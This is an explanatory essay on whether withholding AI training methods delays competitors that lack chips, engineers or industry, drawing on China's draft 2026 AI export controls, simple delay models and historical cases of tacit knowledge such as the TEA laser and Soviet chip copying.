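# Does withholding AI methods slow competitors who are short of engineers, computing power and industry?

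## What is withheld, and why people disagree about its effect

AI companies used to publish most of their technical methods. Through the 2010s they hired academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, and engineers elsewhere read their papers and built on them. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The leading companies now keep many of their methods out of papers, reports and released code, and in October 2026 China's government proposed export controls on some of them. A publication restriction is a rule or choice that keeps a method from the public. One reason for these restrictions is safety, and another is competition, since a company that withholds a method hopes its rivals will take longer to catch up.

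Google's experience with the transformer explains some of the change. In 2017 its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design now used in nearly all large language models. OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, built its GPT models on that design. Albergotti (2024) writes in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that the paper's wide circulation sped up the whole field, including OpenAI. Within six years Google's investors worried that the company had lost its early lead to OpenAI.

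Suppose Google had kept the design to itself. OpenAI would still have had strong researchers and, from 2019, Microsoft's money to spend on chips. It might have found something equivalent within months, or it might have been delayed by years. We can't know which, but the same question comes up for every method that a company now keeps secret. The leader is the developer or country that reaches a capability first, and a follower is one that is still trying to reach it. The effect of hiding an idea depends on what the follower lacks. It may delay a follower that has the chips and engineers and lacks only the idea, but it may barely slow one that has too few chips to use the idea.

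### What it takes to build a large model

A large language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train it, developers feed it text in small fragments called tokens, have it predict each next token, measure the error, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

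The method is whatever someone could write down about this process: the architecture (how the computations connect), the training procedure, and settings such as how far the weights move at each step. Data is a separate ingredient, and so is compute, the computing power that training and running the model use up. Engineers count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single sum or multiplication. A common approximation for training is

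compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where two of the six operations go on making the prediction and four on working out how to correct the weights. The totals are very large. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need about 290 days to perform 10^26 operations. Ten times as many chips would need 29 days. Reading a rival's paper does not change either number, unless the paper shows how to reach the same result with fewer operations.

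Engineers' experience also matters. On a cluster of that size, chips fail every day, numerical errors build up, and a flaw in the data may not be noticeable for weeks. Engineers who have dealt with these problems before recognise the symptoms. Much of what they know is never written down, or loses most of its usefulness when it is. This skill is called know-how, or tacit knowledge.

A project has an engineering bottleneck when its pace is limited by people, compute or industrial plant rather than by knowledge of the method. American universities have this bottleneck. Stanford researchers could all read the transformer paper, but Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Albergotti that the complaint he heard from them most often was that they lacked the compute for their PhD theses.

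### From the bare fact to the finished weights

A company that wants to keep something back has several choices, and they differ a good deal in what they deny a follower.

A company can hide the fact that it has succeeded. Companies with something to sell rarely do this for long, because once a product is on the market, rivals know that it can be built and no longer have to wonder whether to spend money on trying. A company can also show the result but hide the idea behind it. It can reveal the idea, perhaps in a conference talk, but keep the detailed recipe, meaning the settings, the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the list of things that did not work. It can publish the recipe but keep the code. It can also keep the weights, which are the finished model. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model immediately without understanding how its makers trained it.

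A developer may release some of these and withhold others. Most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that users of such a model can see its structure, but the training data, preprocessing and training code stay private. An American company that sells access to a model over the internet shows users neither the structure nor the weights. The argument about delay is mostly about ideas and recipes, since those make up the method. Stolen or downloaded weights raise a different problem, because they give a competitor a finished model without the ability to build the next one.

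### What companies hold back

The best-known restriction on papers is at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The Financial Times reported it in April 2025, and Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts the story as carried by Ars Technica. "Strategic" papers on generative AI must wait six months before release, and researchers often have to persuade several colleagues that a paper should appear. Three former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini models look worse than others. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

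All of this comes from seven unnamed current and former staff members. Their accounts are good evidence that publishing became harder, but not that any competitor was slowed down, which nobody in the story claims. A six-month embargo also differs in kind from permanent secrecy, since those who impose it are betting that a head start of half a year is worth having.

Other companies leave the methods out of what they do publish. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. By February 2024, according to Albergotti, Google was sharing little about how Gemini worked, and Anthropic was publishing its safety research but withholding findings about capabilities for competitive reasons. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries,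 the man reacted as if the question were crazy. Meta was then the only large American company still publishing freely.

### China's Announcement 48

Governments turned to withholding AI methods later. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), lists 23 of the 40 under artificial intelligence. The others concern biomedicine and solar power. The catalogue dates from 2001. ChinaTalk observes that in recent years it has mainly listed technologies in which Chinese producers dominate the world market, such as rare earth processing and the manufacture of magnets and battery materials.

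Six of the draft's AI entries are outright prohibitions and 17 would require a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The prohibitions mostly concern security, and cover, for instance, software that writes and disguises malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data". The licensing entries have more to do with methods. For a large model above certain thresholds, they cover the weights, saved intermediate versions, source code, architecture design, and techniques for training the model efficiently and running it fast.

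This entry covers any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten. The draft defines the top ten loosely. ChinaTalk notes that a model could rank on overall performance, specialised capabilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, among other grounds, and that the draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

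The compute threshold catches nothing at present. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that ChinaTalk cites, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations by 20 October 2026, a fifth of the limit. Four Chinese models did exceed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. A model can be so large on so little compute because Chinese developers, short of chips, favour a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any given token. The name of one of the Alibaba models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters of which 95 billion are active at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 35 trillion tokens (a figure assumed here for illustration), the approximation above gives

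6 × (95 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations.

If every parameter were active, the compute would be about 5 × 10^26, well over the limit. So the parameter threshold covers China's most capable models, but for now the compute threshold does not.

Other entries cover the engineering around the model. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the fullest English summary of the list, they include techniques for connecting more than 10,000 AI chips, keeping such a cluster running when parts fail, and scheduling work across different kinds of chips. They also include methods by which AI agents plan tasks and use tools. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the list also covers the design of chips built at 14 nanometres or finer, or with advanced packaging that places or stacks several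 chips together. Chinese officials thus want to guard written knowledge about engineering as well as about models, which is relevant to the view that engineering decides the race.

The exemptions narrow these controls by a good deal. Listed AI technology already in the public domain through an academic paper or open-source release is exempt, much as American export rules exempt fundamental research. For restricted technology that a company wants to release as open source for the first time, the ministry proposes automatic licences. Xie and Huang (2026) quote the ministry's description of this process, which amounts to "export on filing", in their Xinhua news agency report, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. The ministry's list of cases for automatic licensing does not mention first academic papers on restricted methods, so their treatment is less clear than that of new open-source releases.

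Selling access is also allowed. Foreign customers may use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface, and only moving the model itself onto machines abroad counts as export. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain the reasoning: a customer who sends requests and receives answers does not thereby obtain the weights or the source code. (Such a customer can still attempt distillation, which means training another model on those answers.)

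The draft therefore restricts private transfers most. A Chinese company might find it easier to publish a method than to license it to one foreign buyer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes the existing procedure for restricted technology, under which an exporter waits up to 30 working days for permission to begin substantive negotiations and up to 15 more for the permit after signing. ChinaTalk also sees a reason for laboratories preparing very large models to release them early, because anything a company publishes before the rule becomes final is exempt. Although the draft is meant to tighten control, it could lead companies to publish more methods for a few months.

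Officials say that the measure is meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that it targets no country. ChinaTalk classes the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory chips and large clusters as mainly protection of intellectual property. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) prints in full the ministry's answers to reporters, which say that the ministries intend to take technologies off the list once they are no longer advanced. This fits ChinaTalk's reading, because it makes more sense for a government guarding a lead than for one worried about dangerous software, which stays dangerous after better software exists. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July 2026 Reuters report that officials had also considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones, and had discussed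 this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI.

The period for public comment closed on 15 November 2026, and it is hard to establish what happened next. The article by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, dated 3 December, still treats the list as a draft, but its wording suggests that the firm wrote it before the deadline. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign owner take control of it. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. On 30 November the Commerce Ministry announced separate controls on certain legged robots and their software, in force from 29 December. Those rules leave out motion-control technology for basic research, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制*.

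### Those who think the secrets decide it, and those who think the teams do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for guarding methods in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. His argument starts from algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. He put the pace at about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of roughly three. If the leader kept all of this progress private and the follower discovered none of it independently, the follower would need ten times as much compute to make up for two years of progress, and a hundred times as much to make up for four. Aschenbrenner thought the ideas American laboratories were then developing, especially ways to keep improving models as the supply of internet text ran out, would matter for years, and that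 the laboratories guarded them very badly.

Aschenbrenner, however, did not see China as short of industry. He thought it might build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, and he worried about stolen methods because they would let China use that capacity. His argument is therefore strongest for a competitor with spare industrial capacity.

Some laboratory heads make similar claims. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. If he is right, leaking those few lines could be very costly. He has an interest in the matter, since his company holds such secrets and has asked the government to help protect them.

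Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, took the other side in an interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He argued that when a technology is changing fast, a closed model protects a company only temporarily, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said a company's real asset is its team, which gains know-how by doing the work. He thought DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers, and he named the American ban on advanced chips as a bigger problem than money. Liang also has an interest here, because openness helped DeepSeek build its reputation when it was a follower.

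In the same interview, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed about twice the compute of the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training, and twice again because they got less out of their data. This fits his position less neatly, since much of that fourfold gap comes from methods. Liang and Aschenbrenner therefore agree that better methods can substitute for compute, but they disagree about how large the gap can grow and whether a capable team can close it on its own within months.

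Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's operations in China, had argued something close to Liang's view in *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee thought that the great discovery, deep learning, had already been made and that what remained was mostly implementation. Large numbers of competent engineers, plenty of data and hungry entrepreneurs would now count for more than a few brilliant researchers, which favoured China. But he was writing when nearly every important method appeared in a public paper within weeks. Even if implementation decides who leads when everyone has the methods, that is not much evidence about what happens when some competitors lack them.

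Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness was mostly good in the short and medium term because it spreads useful technology faster. He was more worried about the period just before very advanced AI, when openness about methods would bring competitors closer together and a leader with close rivals could not easily stop to make its system safe. On this view, a few months of delay could be very valuable if the leader uses them for safety, though a company that wants the time to sell its product will value it differently.

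## How a withheld method turns into months of delay

If the leader doesn't publish how it built an AI model, a follower has to find out some other way. Whether or not the leader publishes, the follower also has to hire engineers, buy chips and connect them to a power supply. How long secrecy delays the follower depends on how these jobs overlap and which ones must wait for others. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the main possibilities.

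Let K be the number of months the follower takes to obtain the method, counted from the day the leader first shows the capability. Let E be the number of months the follower takes to assemble the people and equipment it needs. Suppose K is 1 if the leader publishes the method and 9 if the leader withholds it. K is above zero even for a published method, because copying an idea takes work. Bostrom notes that this delay gives the inventor a short effective monopoly even without secrecy.

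The follower then has to train its model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete with them, uses three months as an example length for a training run. In that case, a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still finish training three months later, and the leader would have made further progress by then. The run takes the same time with or without secrecy, so it adds to the catch-up lag but not to the delay that secrecy causes.

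### Building while searching

Suppose first that the follower can look for the method and assemble its plant at the same time. It can start training when it has finished both, so the slower job decides the date:

delay = max(K withheld, E) − max(K published, E)

If the plant takes 18 months, the follower is ready after 18 months whether the method is published or secret. It has the method by month 9 at the latest and then waits for chips, so secrecy causes no delay. If the plant takes 6 months, the follower is ready after 6 months with a published method and after 9 with a secret one, a delay of 3 months. Adding a three-month training run makes its catch-up lag 9 months with a published method and 12 with a secret one. Secrecy causes only a quarter of the 12-month lag, though someone who saw only the total might attribute all of it to secrecy.

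Project managers use the same reasoning. The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, and it sets the length of the project. Any other task has slack, which is how late it can run before it delays the project. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) uses this framework to work out how one government could best delay another's first nuclear weapons. In its introductory example, interference with any task on the critical path delays the project by two weeks. A longer task off the critical path has two weeks of slack, but interference sets it back by six, so the project loses four weeks. The best target is therefore not always on the critical path. Secrecy can likewise delay a follower whose main problem is plant, if it adds more time to the search for a method than that search has slack. With a six-month plant, the search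 for a published method has 5 months of slack. Secrecy adds 8 months to the search, so the delay is 8 − 5 = 3 months, the same as before.

The country in Brown and colleagues' model can also respond to interference by spending more on some tasks to finish them sooner, down to a minimum time, or by choosing among three ways of enriching uranium. An AI company could likewise assign more researchers to finding the missing method. If that cut the search from 9 months to 7, secrecy would delay the company by only 1 month.

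Restrictions on chips make secrecy less useful in this arrangement. If export controls lengthen the follower's building time from 6 months to 12, the follower finishes in month 12 whether or not the leader also hides the method. A government that has already slowed a rival by restricting chips may therefore gain nothing by also restricting papers.

### Building only after the method is known

Some plants can't usefully be built until the follower knows the method, because engineers can't design a factory around a process that nobody on the project understands. The follower then has to learn the method before it builds, so it is ready after K + E months. If the plant takes 18 months to build, the follower is ready after 19 months if the leader publishes and 27 if it doesn't. If the plant takes six months, the totals are 7 and 15. Withholding the method delays the follower by the full 8 months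 in both cases, however short of industry it is.

Germany's wartime reactor programme came close to this, because the plant it needed depended on which material it chose to slow neutrons. An AI company, by contrast, can usually order chips and build a data centre before it chooses a training method, because most AI chips can run many kinds of model. Other choices, such as how to connect the chips, may depend more on the design of the model.

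Most real projects probably fall between these two arrangements. Suppose the plant takes 18 months to build and the follower gets the method at month 9. If the follower can do the first 12 months of work without the method, secrecy causes no delay. If it can do only the first 4, it has to wait 5 months. The building time is the same in both examples, so the difference in delay comes from how much of the work can go ahead without the method.

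### Searching and training on the same chips

So far, searching for the method has not slowed the building of the plant. But AI researchers find methods largely by running experiments, which need the same chips as the final training run. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI laboratories goes on experiments. The same engineers may also have to do both jobs.

Suppose that a follower has 1 unit of compute a month and the final run needs 6 units. If the leader publishes, the follower still needs 3 units of experiments to get the method working on its own data and machines. If the leader publishes nothing, it needs 12. The total is 9 units in one case and 18 in the other, so the follower needs 9 months or 18, and secrecy doubles the time. The delay is the extra experimental compute divided by the compute available each month, so it depends heavily on how much the follower has:

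| Follower's compute per month | Time if the method is published | Time if it is withheld | Delay from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1 unit | 9 months | 18 months | 9 months |
| Half a unit | 18 months | 36 months | 18 months |

An engineering bottleneck can therefore make secrecy either useless or more damaging. If the follower is waiting for buildings and power while its researchers search for the method with resources they already have, the search adds no delay. If the researchers and the training run need the same few chips, every failed experiment postpones the run. A competitor short of compute therefore has little to fear from secrecy only in the first situation. The effects of chip controls and secrecy overlap when the follower can build while it searches, but reinforce each other when search and training compete for compute.

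This result assumes that the follower uses the leader's method. The follower might instead reach the same capability with an older, public method that uses more compute. If the older method needed 10 units and no experiments, the follower would finish in 10 months, and secrecy would delay it by 1 month instead of 9. Searching for the leader's method is worthwhile only if the older method needs more than 18 units, three times as much as the new one. Withholding small improvements is therefore an unreliable way to delay a follower, who can do without them.

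### What limits the wait for a method

K can't grow without limit, because the follower has two ways to get the method. It can rediscover the method itself, or it can learn it from someone else, for example from a departing employee or from another company that publishes the same idea. The follower gets the method when the first of these happens:

K withheld = the smaller of (time to rediscovery, time to leakage)

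If rediscovery takes 9 months and leakage would take 24, K is 9. K would still be 9 if the leader improved its security enough to double the time to leakage. Stronger security helps when the method would leak before the follower rediscovers it. Suppose that the method leaks after 4 months, and that the follower takes 6 months to build its plant and searches for the method while building. The follower then gets the method before it needs it, so withholding the method has caused no delay.

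No one knows in advance when a competitor will rediscover the method or when it will leak, and this uncertainty also works against the leader. If each has an independent one-in-twelve chance of happening in any month, the average wait is 12 months for either one alone but a little over 6 months for whichever comes first.

Once the leader has shown its result, the follower also knows that a solution exists. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had done it. The follower should therefore take less time to rediscover the method than the leader took to discover it.

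### Constant and growing lags

A company that keeps every method secret usually won't pull further ahead with each one if the follower eventually gets them all. Suppose the leader finds a new method every six months, in months 0, 6, 12 and 18, and the follower obtains each one nine months later, in months 9, 15, 21 and 27. After the first nine months, the follower always lacks one or two methods and stays nine months behind.

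The gap in compute also stays constant. At Aschenbrenner's pace of algorithmic progress, roughly threefold a year, a follower whose methods are always nine months old needs about 2.4 times as much compute as the leader for the same result. His tenfold and hundredfold gaps assume that the follower obtains none of the new methods. Much of the disagreement about secrecy is about whether followers get new methods late or not at all.

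The lag grows if the follower can't absorb methods as fast as the leader produces them. Suppose the leader shows a new generation of model every nine months. If it publishes its methods, the follower with 1 unit of compute a month needs nine months to match each generation, so it stays nine months behind. If the leader publishes nothing, that follower needs 18 months for each generation and matches the first three in months 18, 36 and 54. The leader showed them in months 0, 9 and 18, so the lag grows from 18 months to 27 and then to 36.

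A sensible follower would try to avoid falling further behind by skipping a generation of methods, which it could do if the newest method works without the earlier ones. More chips would also help, as would a leak that replaced months of experiments. Secrecy makes the lag grow only if the follower repeatedly has to redo most of the leader's search with scarce resources.

In April 2026 Epoch AI described the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier as roughly constant. We would expect this if followers eventually learn withheld methods, only later. But it is weak evidence, because a stable gap in compute could produce the same pattern. Epoch AI guesses that the gap between Chinese and American models has stayed steady because the gap in their compute has.

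### When the follower can decide to stop

The arithmetic so far treats the follower's effort as fixed, but a follower that learns it will get no help might work harder or give up. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model this decision with two states competing over AI. The leader starts with more discoveries than the follower. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which has some chance of producing one more discovery. One discovery, nobody knows which, will be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. After each round, the leader decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

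The two states can make a bargain. The follower stops its own research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one to keep the gap between them constant. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the follower gets useful technology without paying for research. If either side cheats, the sharing ends and they race.

Stafford and Trager find a "Hopeless Laggard" effect when the ordinary discoveries made along the way are worth little. A follower that is far enough behind then stops researching, even if the leader shares nothing, because it has little chance of winning. After that, the gap grows with every discovery the leader makes. In this case secrecy does more than delay the follower, because the follower leaves the race.

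When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the follower keeps researching however far behind it is. The leader may then agree to share its discoveries only if the follower is close enough to threaten it, and the follower may agree to stop researching only if it isn't too close to the leader. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks" effect. In one of their worked examples, a state that researches has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period. Both sides accept the bargain when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the follower would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather not share. If losing the race does only a quarter as much harm, the leader refuses to share at any gap, because a race no longer threatens it enough.

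If the leader in the same example shares nothing and both sides keep researching, each period has a 24% chance (0.4 × 0.6) that only the leader makes a discovery, which widens the gap, and the same chance that only the follower does, which narrows it. Chance can widen or narrow the gap a lot, but secrecy does not make it grow on average. At a 40% chance per period, a follower two discoveries behind takes an average of five periods to make those two discoveries.

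These results depend on assumptions that fit competition over ideas better than competition over chips. Both states pay the same for research and have the same chance of success, so a follower with a tenth of the compute would discover things as fast as the leader. Neither state has to build plants, and a follower can use shared knowledge in the next period. The model also assumes that a leader's discovery of a method doesn't make it easier for the follower to find the same method. Stafford and Trager leave that effect, "proof of the possible", to later work.

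A shortage of chips would probably change the bargaining. A follower that is two discoveries behind and also short of chips is a weaker threat than the gap in knowledge suggests, so the leader has less reason to share with it. Stafford and Trager find that paying a follower to stay out can fail where sharing knowledge works. Payments let the gap widen until the follower can no longer credibly threaten to race, and the leader could then stop paying. A follower that foresees this refuses the deal. A follower without chips might have the same worry about a promise to share methods, since the leader could break it at little risk.

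### A fixed number of ideas

*Openness makes the AI race worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler model resembling Bostrom's argument. It assumes that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level abilities, requires a fixed number of ideas. Once a team has all of them, it can start implementation, which takes several months to a few years. If each team keeps its ideas secret, the one that finds them all fastest gets a head start, whereas if everyone publishes, many teams start implementing at nearly the same time. The author calls the model oversimplified and uses it to argue that teams committed to safety should keep their key ideas among themselves.

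Suppose a technology requires ten ideas, which take 12 months to implement once found. The leader finds one idea every 3 months and the follower one every 5. If both keep their ideas secret, the leader finishes in month 42 and the follower in month 62. If they publish everything and never duplicate each other's work, they have all ten ideas after about 19 months and both finish around month 31. Secrecy therefore gives the leader a 20-month lead but delays its own finish by about 11 months, which makes sense for a leader that values its lead more than getting the technology sooner.

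If the follower has fewer chips and needs 30 months for implementation, the leader keeps an 18-month lead even when everyone publishes. Bostrom makes the same point when he says that once everyone has the same algorithms, differences in performance come mainly from compute and data. He adds that closed development favours large groups more than their size alone would suggest, since each group has to make every discovery itself. Openness helps a small group that can add one last idea to those already shared, so long as it has the hardware to use it.

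Secrecy looks powerful in the forum model because a follower can't start without every withheld idea. Suppose that a follower has a 90% chance of obtaining each of ten ideas within a year, independently of the others. Its chance of obtaining all ten is only 35%, so the ten secrets together can delay it longer than any one of them would, even though each is likely to leak. But if each idea only makes training somewhat cheaper, a follower with nine of the ten can go ahead and pay a little more for compute.

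Companies also usually build data centres and train models while they are still looking for better methods, and they find some of those methods by training the models. A follower can therefore build during part of the time it spends searching for ideas. The post also accepts that others may reinvent a secret idea, or find a better one that makes it obsolete. Because particular techniques go out of date quickly, it recommends concentrating secrecy on fundamental understanding of how learning works, which may stay useful for decades. Most of what AI companies now withhold is architectures, settings and training procedures, which on this view are likely to lose their value soonest.

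## What a paper tells a follower and what its engineers must still learn

A follower that gets hold of a leader's method, from a paper or a leak, still has to make it work on its own machines. How long that takes depends on how much of the leader's experience comes with the written description.

### What goes into a paper and what stays out

A technical paper is often most valuable for showing researchers which idea to pursue. They could have spent the next year on any of a dozen ideas, and from the paper they learn that one of them works and roughly how well. A good paper also gives them the recipe, the settings and the measurements behind its claims.

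Published settings can save a follower a lot of compute. Suppose a model has three important settings, its engineers want to try five values of each, and each trial uses a hundredth as much compute as the final training run. Trying all 125 combinations would take 1.25 times as much compute as the final run. Engineers search more efficiently than this, but a follower that can copy the values avoids most of the search.

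Authors leave out most of what went wrong. They may have tried thirty changes to an architecture, kept four and described only those, so readers will probably try some of the other twenty-six again. Authors also rarely explain how they recognised a fault, how long they waited before stopping a bad run, or how a team of fifty divided the work of keeping a cluster running. They omit some of this to protect a lead, some because journals have no room for it, and some because they don't realise it matters. A company that lifted every restriction on what its researchers publish would therefore still produce incomplete papers.

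### A laser that nobody built from the literature

*The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), follows laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The TEA laser ran on carbon dioxide at ordinary atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had made a gas laser work much above half that pressure. The difficulty was passing electricity evenly through the gas without causing a spark. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Origin", had one working in early 1968. The design stayed classified for two years, until Origin announced it in 1970.

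The laser is a good case for studying know-how because a shortage of money or industrial plant was unlikely to explain a laboratory's failure to build one. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had all learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers Collins mapped involved someone moving for a longer period. In two cases scientists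 tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and they failed.

Scientists withheld some of the missing information on purpose. One at Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about.

But the people who had built the laser often didn't know themselves which details mattered. One said he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. For example, one British laboratory received the correct equations for the curve of the electrodes, along with the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not do. Another British laboratory filed the shape roughly by hand from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both of those lasers worked,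 so the precision was unnecessary. Collins thought that the first laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to its neighbour.

According to the study, Origin had the more advanced version of the laser running by the autumn of 1968 and kept it classified until 1970. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind in building it, so two years of classification gave Origin a short lead over the strongest followers. Weaker laboratories were still struggling more than a year after the announcement, even though they had the papers.

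Collins admitted that he had picked a field that suited his argument, since the technique was too new for students to have learned it in their ordinary training. His *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001) describes a second case, with a much longer delay. Western laboratories took about twenty years, until 1999, to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Collins attributes at least some of that delay to know-how that had not reached them.

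### Copying chips and jet engines

The Soviet electronics industry had much more than papers to work from. In the early 1960s, according to Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), the minister in charge of it received an American integrated circuit and ordered his engineers to copy it exactly within three months. Copying became policy, and Soviet agents and front companies later obtained designs, chips and, by American intelligence estimates, at least two thousand Western chipmaking machines. Yet a CIA study in 1985 found that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola processors kept appearing about five years after the originals. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, chips five years behind have less than a fifth as many.

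A finished chip shows what its makers achieved but little about how they did it. The temperatures, the purity of the chemicals and the adjustments that raise the share of working chips leave few traces for a copier to find. Copying also guarantees some lag, because nobody can start until the original is on sale. But the Soviet Union was also short of pure materials and spare parts, and it had few commercial customers to pay for mass production, so we can't tell from Miller's account how much of the five-year lag came from missing know-how.

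Andrea and Mauro Gilli think such problems have become worse with time. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that, contrary to the common view, a country that starts late can save time and money by copying only if it can acquire the necessary industry fairly easily and the leader's know-how spreads. Both conditions held around 1900. Germany quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship. Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two warships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

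They argue that complexity has since undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Each part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts, and engineers learn to find these faults mainly by building earlier aircraft. This knowledge is spread across large organisations, and spies can't easily copy it. In an article for War on the Rocks, the Gillis cite Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, and his co-authors, who said that knowledge that can't be written down is hard to steal.

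A follower can take a jet engine apart and measure it, for example, but it can't tell from the parts how the maker cast the blades or which batches the inspectors rejected. In a turbofan, the type of engine that modern fighters use, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter. China developed its J-11B fighter through joint production and reverse engineering of the Russian Su-27. *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a 2011 study from the National Defense University in the United States, notes that the J-11B still depended on engines imported from Russia. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, describes China's later drive to make its own engines as a mixed success.

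Robert Farley, a scholar of military technology, accepted the argument for the most complex systems but questioned how far it applies beyond them. He wrote in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that much of the spread of weapons that worries governments involves things that are much easier to master, such as cruise missiles. China has also overtaken the United States in some areas. Trimble, in *The Weekly Debrief*, credits it with an air-to-air missile that outranges Raytheon's best and with fielding a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon first. It has made progress with engines since the Gillis wrote, and at the 2021 Zhuhai air show it displayed J-20 stealth fighters with engines built in China. Chinese engineers have acquired a good deal of the know-how, though it took them decades.

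### The same furnaces, with and without teachers

Making chips and jet engines takes specialised equipment as well as skill, so it is hard to tell how much the skill contributed. Giorcelli and Li (2026) separated the two in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, using the records of Chinese steel plants.

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build duplicates of Soviet factories. It promised machinery, blueprints, and specialists who would spend an average of three years training engineers, supervisors and technicians. Almost everything arrived late. After the two governments fell out, the Soviet Union stopped the deliveries and withdrew its experts in July 1960. By then, 98 of 304 steel plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept using older Chinese equipment.

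Accidents had a lot to do with which Chinese steel plants got Soviet equipment and training. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were meant to copy the same blast-furnace works in Volgograd. A fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts were delayed because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, so they trained the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. A specialist who visited in the early 1960s found Baotou making high-quality steel with systematic checks. At Tangshan, which had the same modern equipment, he saw workers copying Soviet designs without understanding them and producing an enormous amount of scrap.

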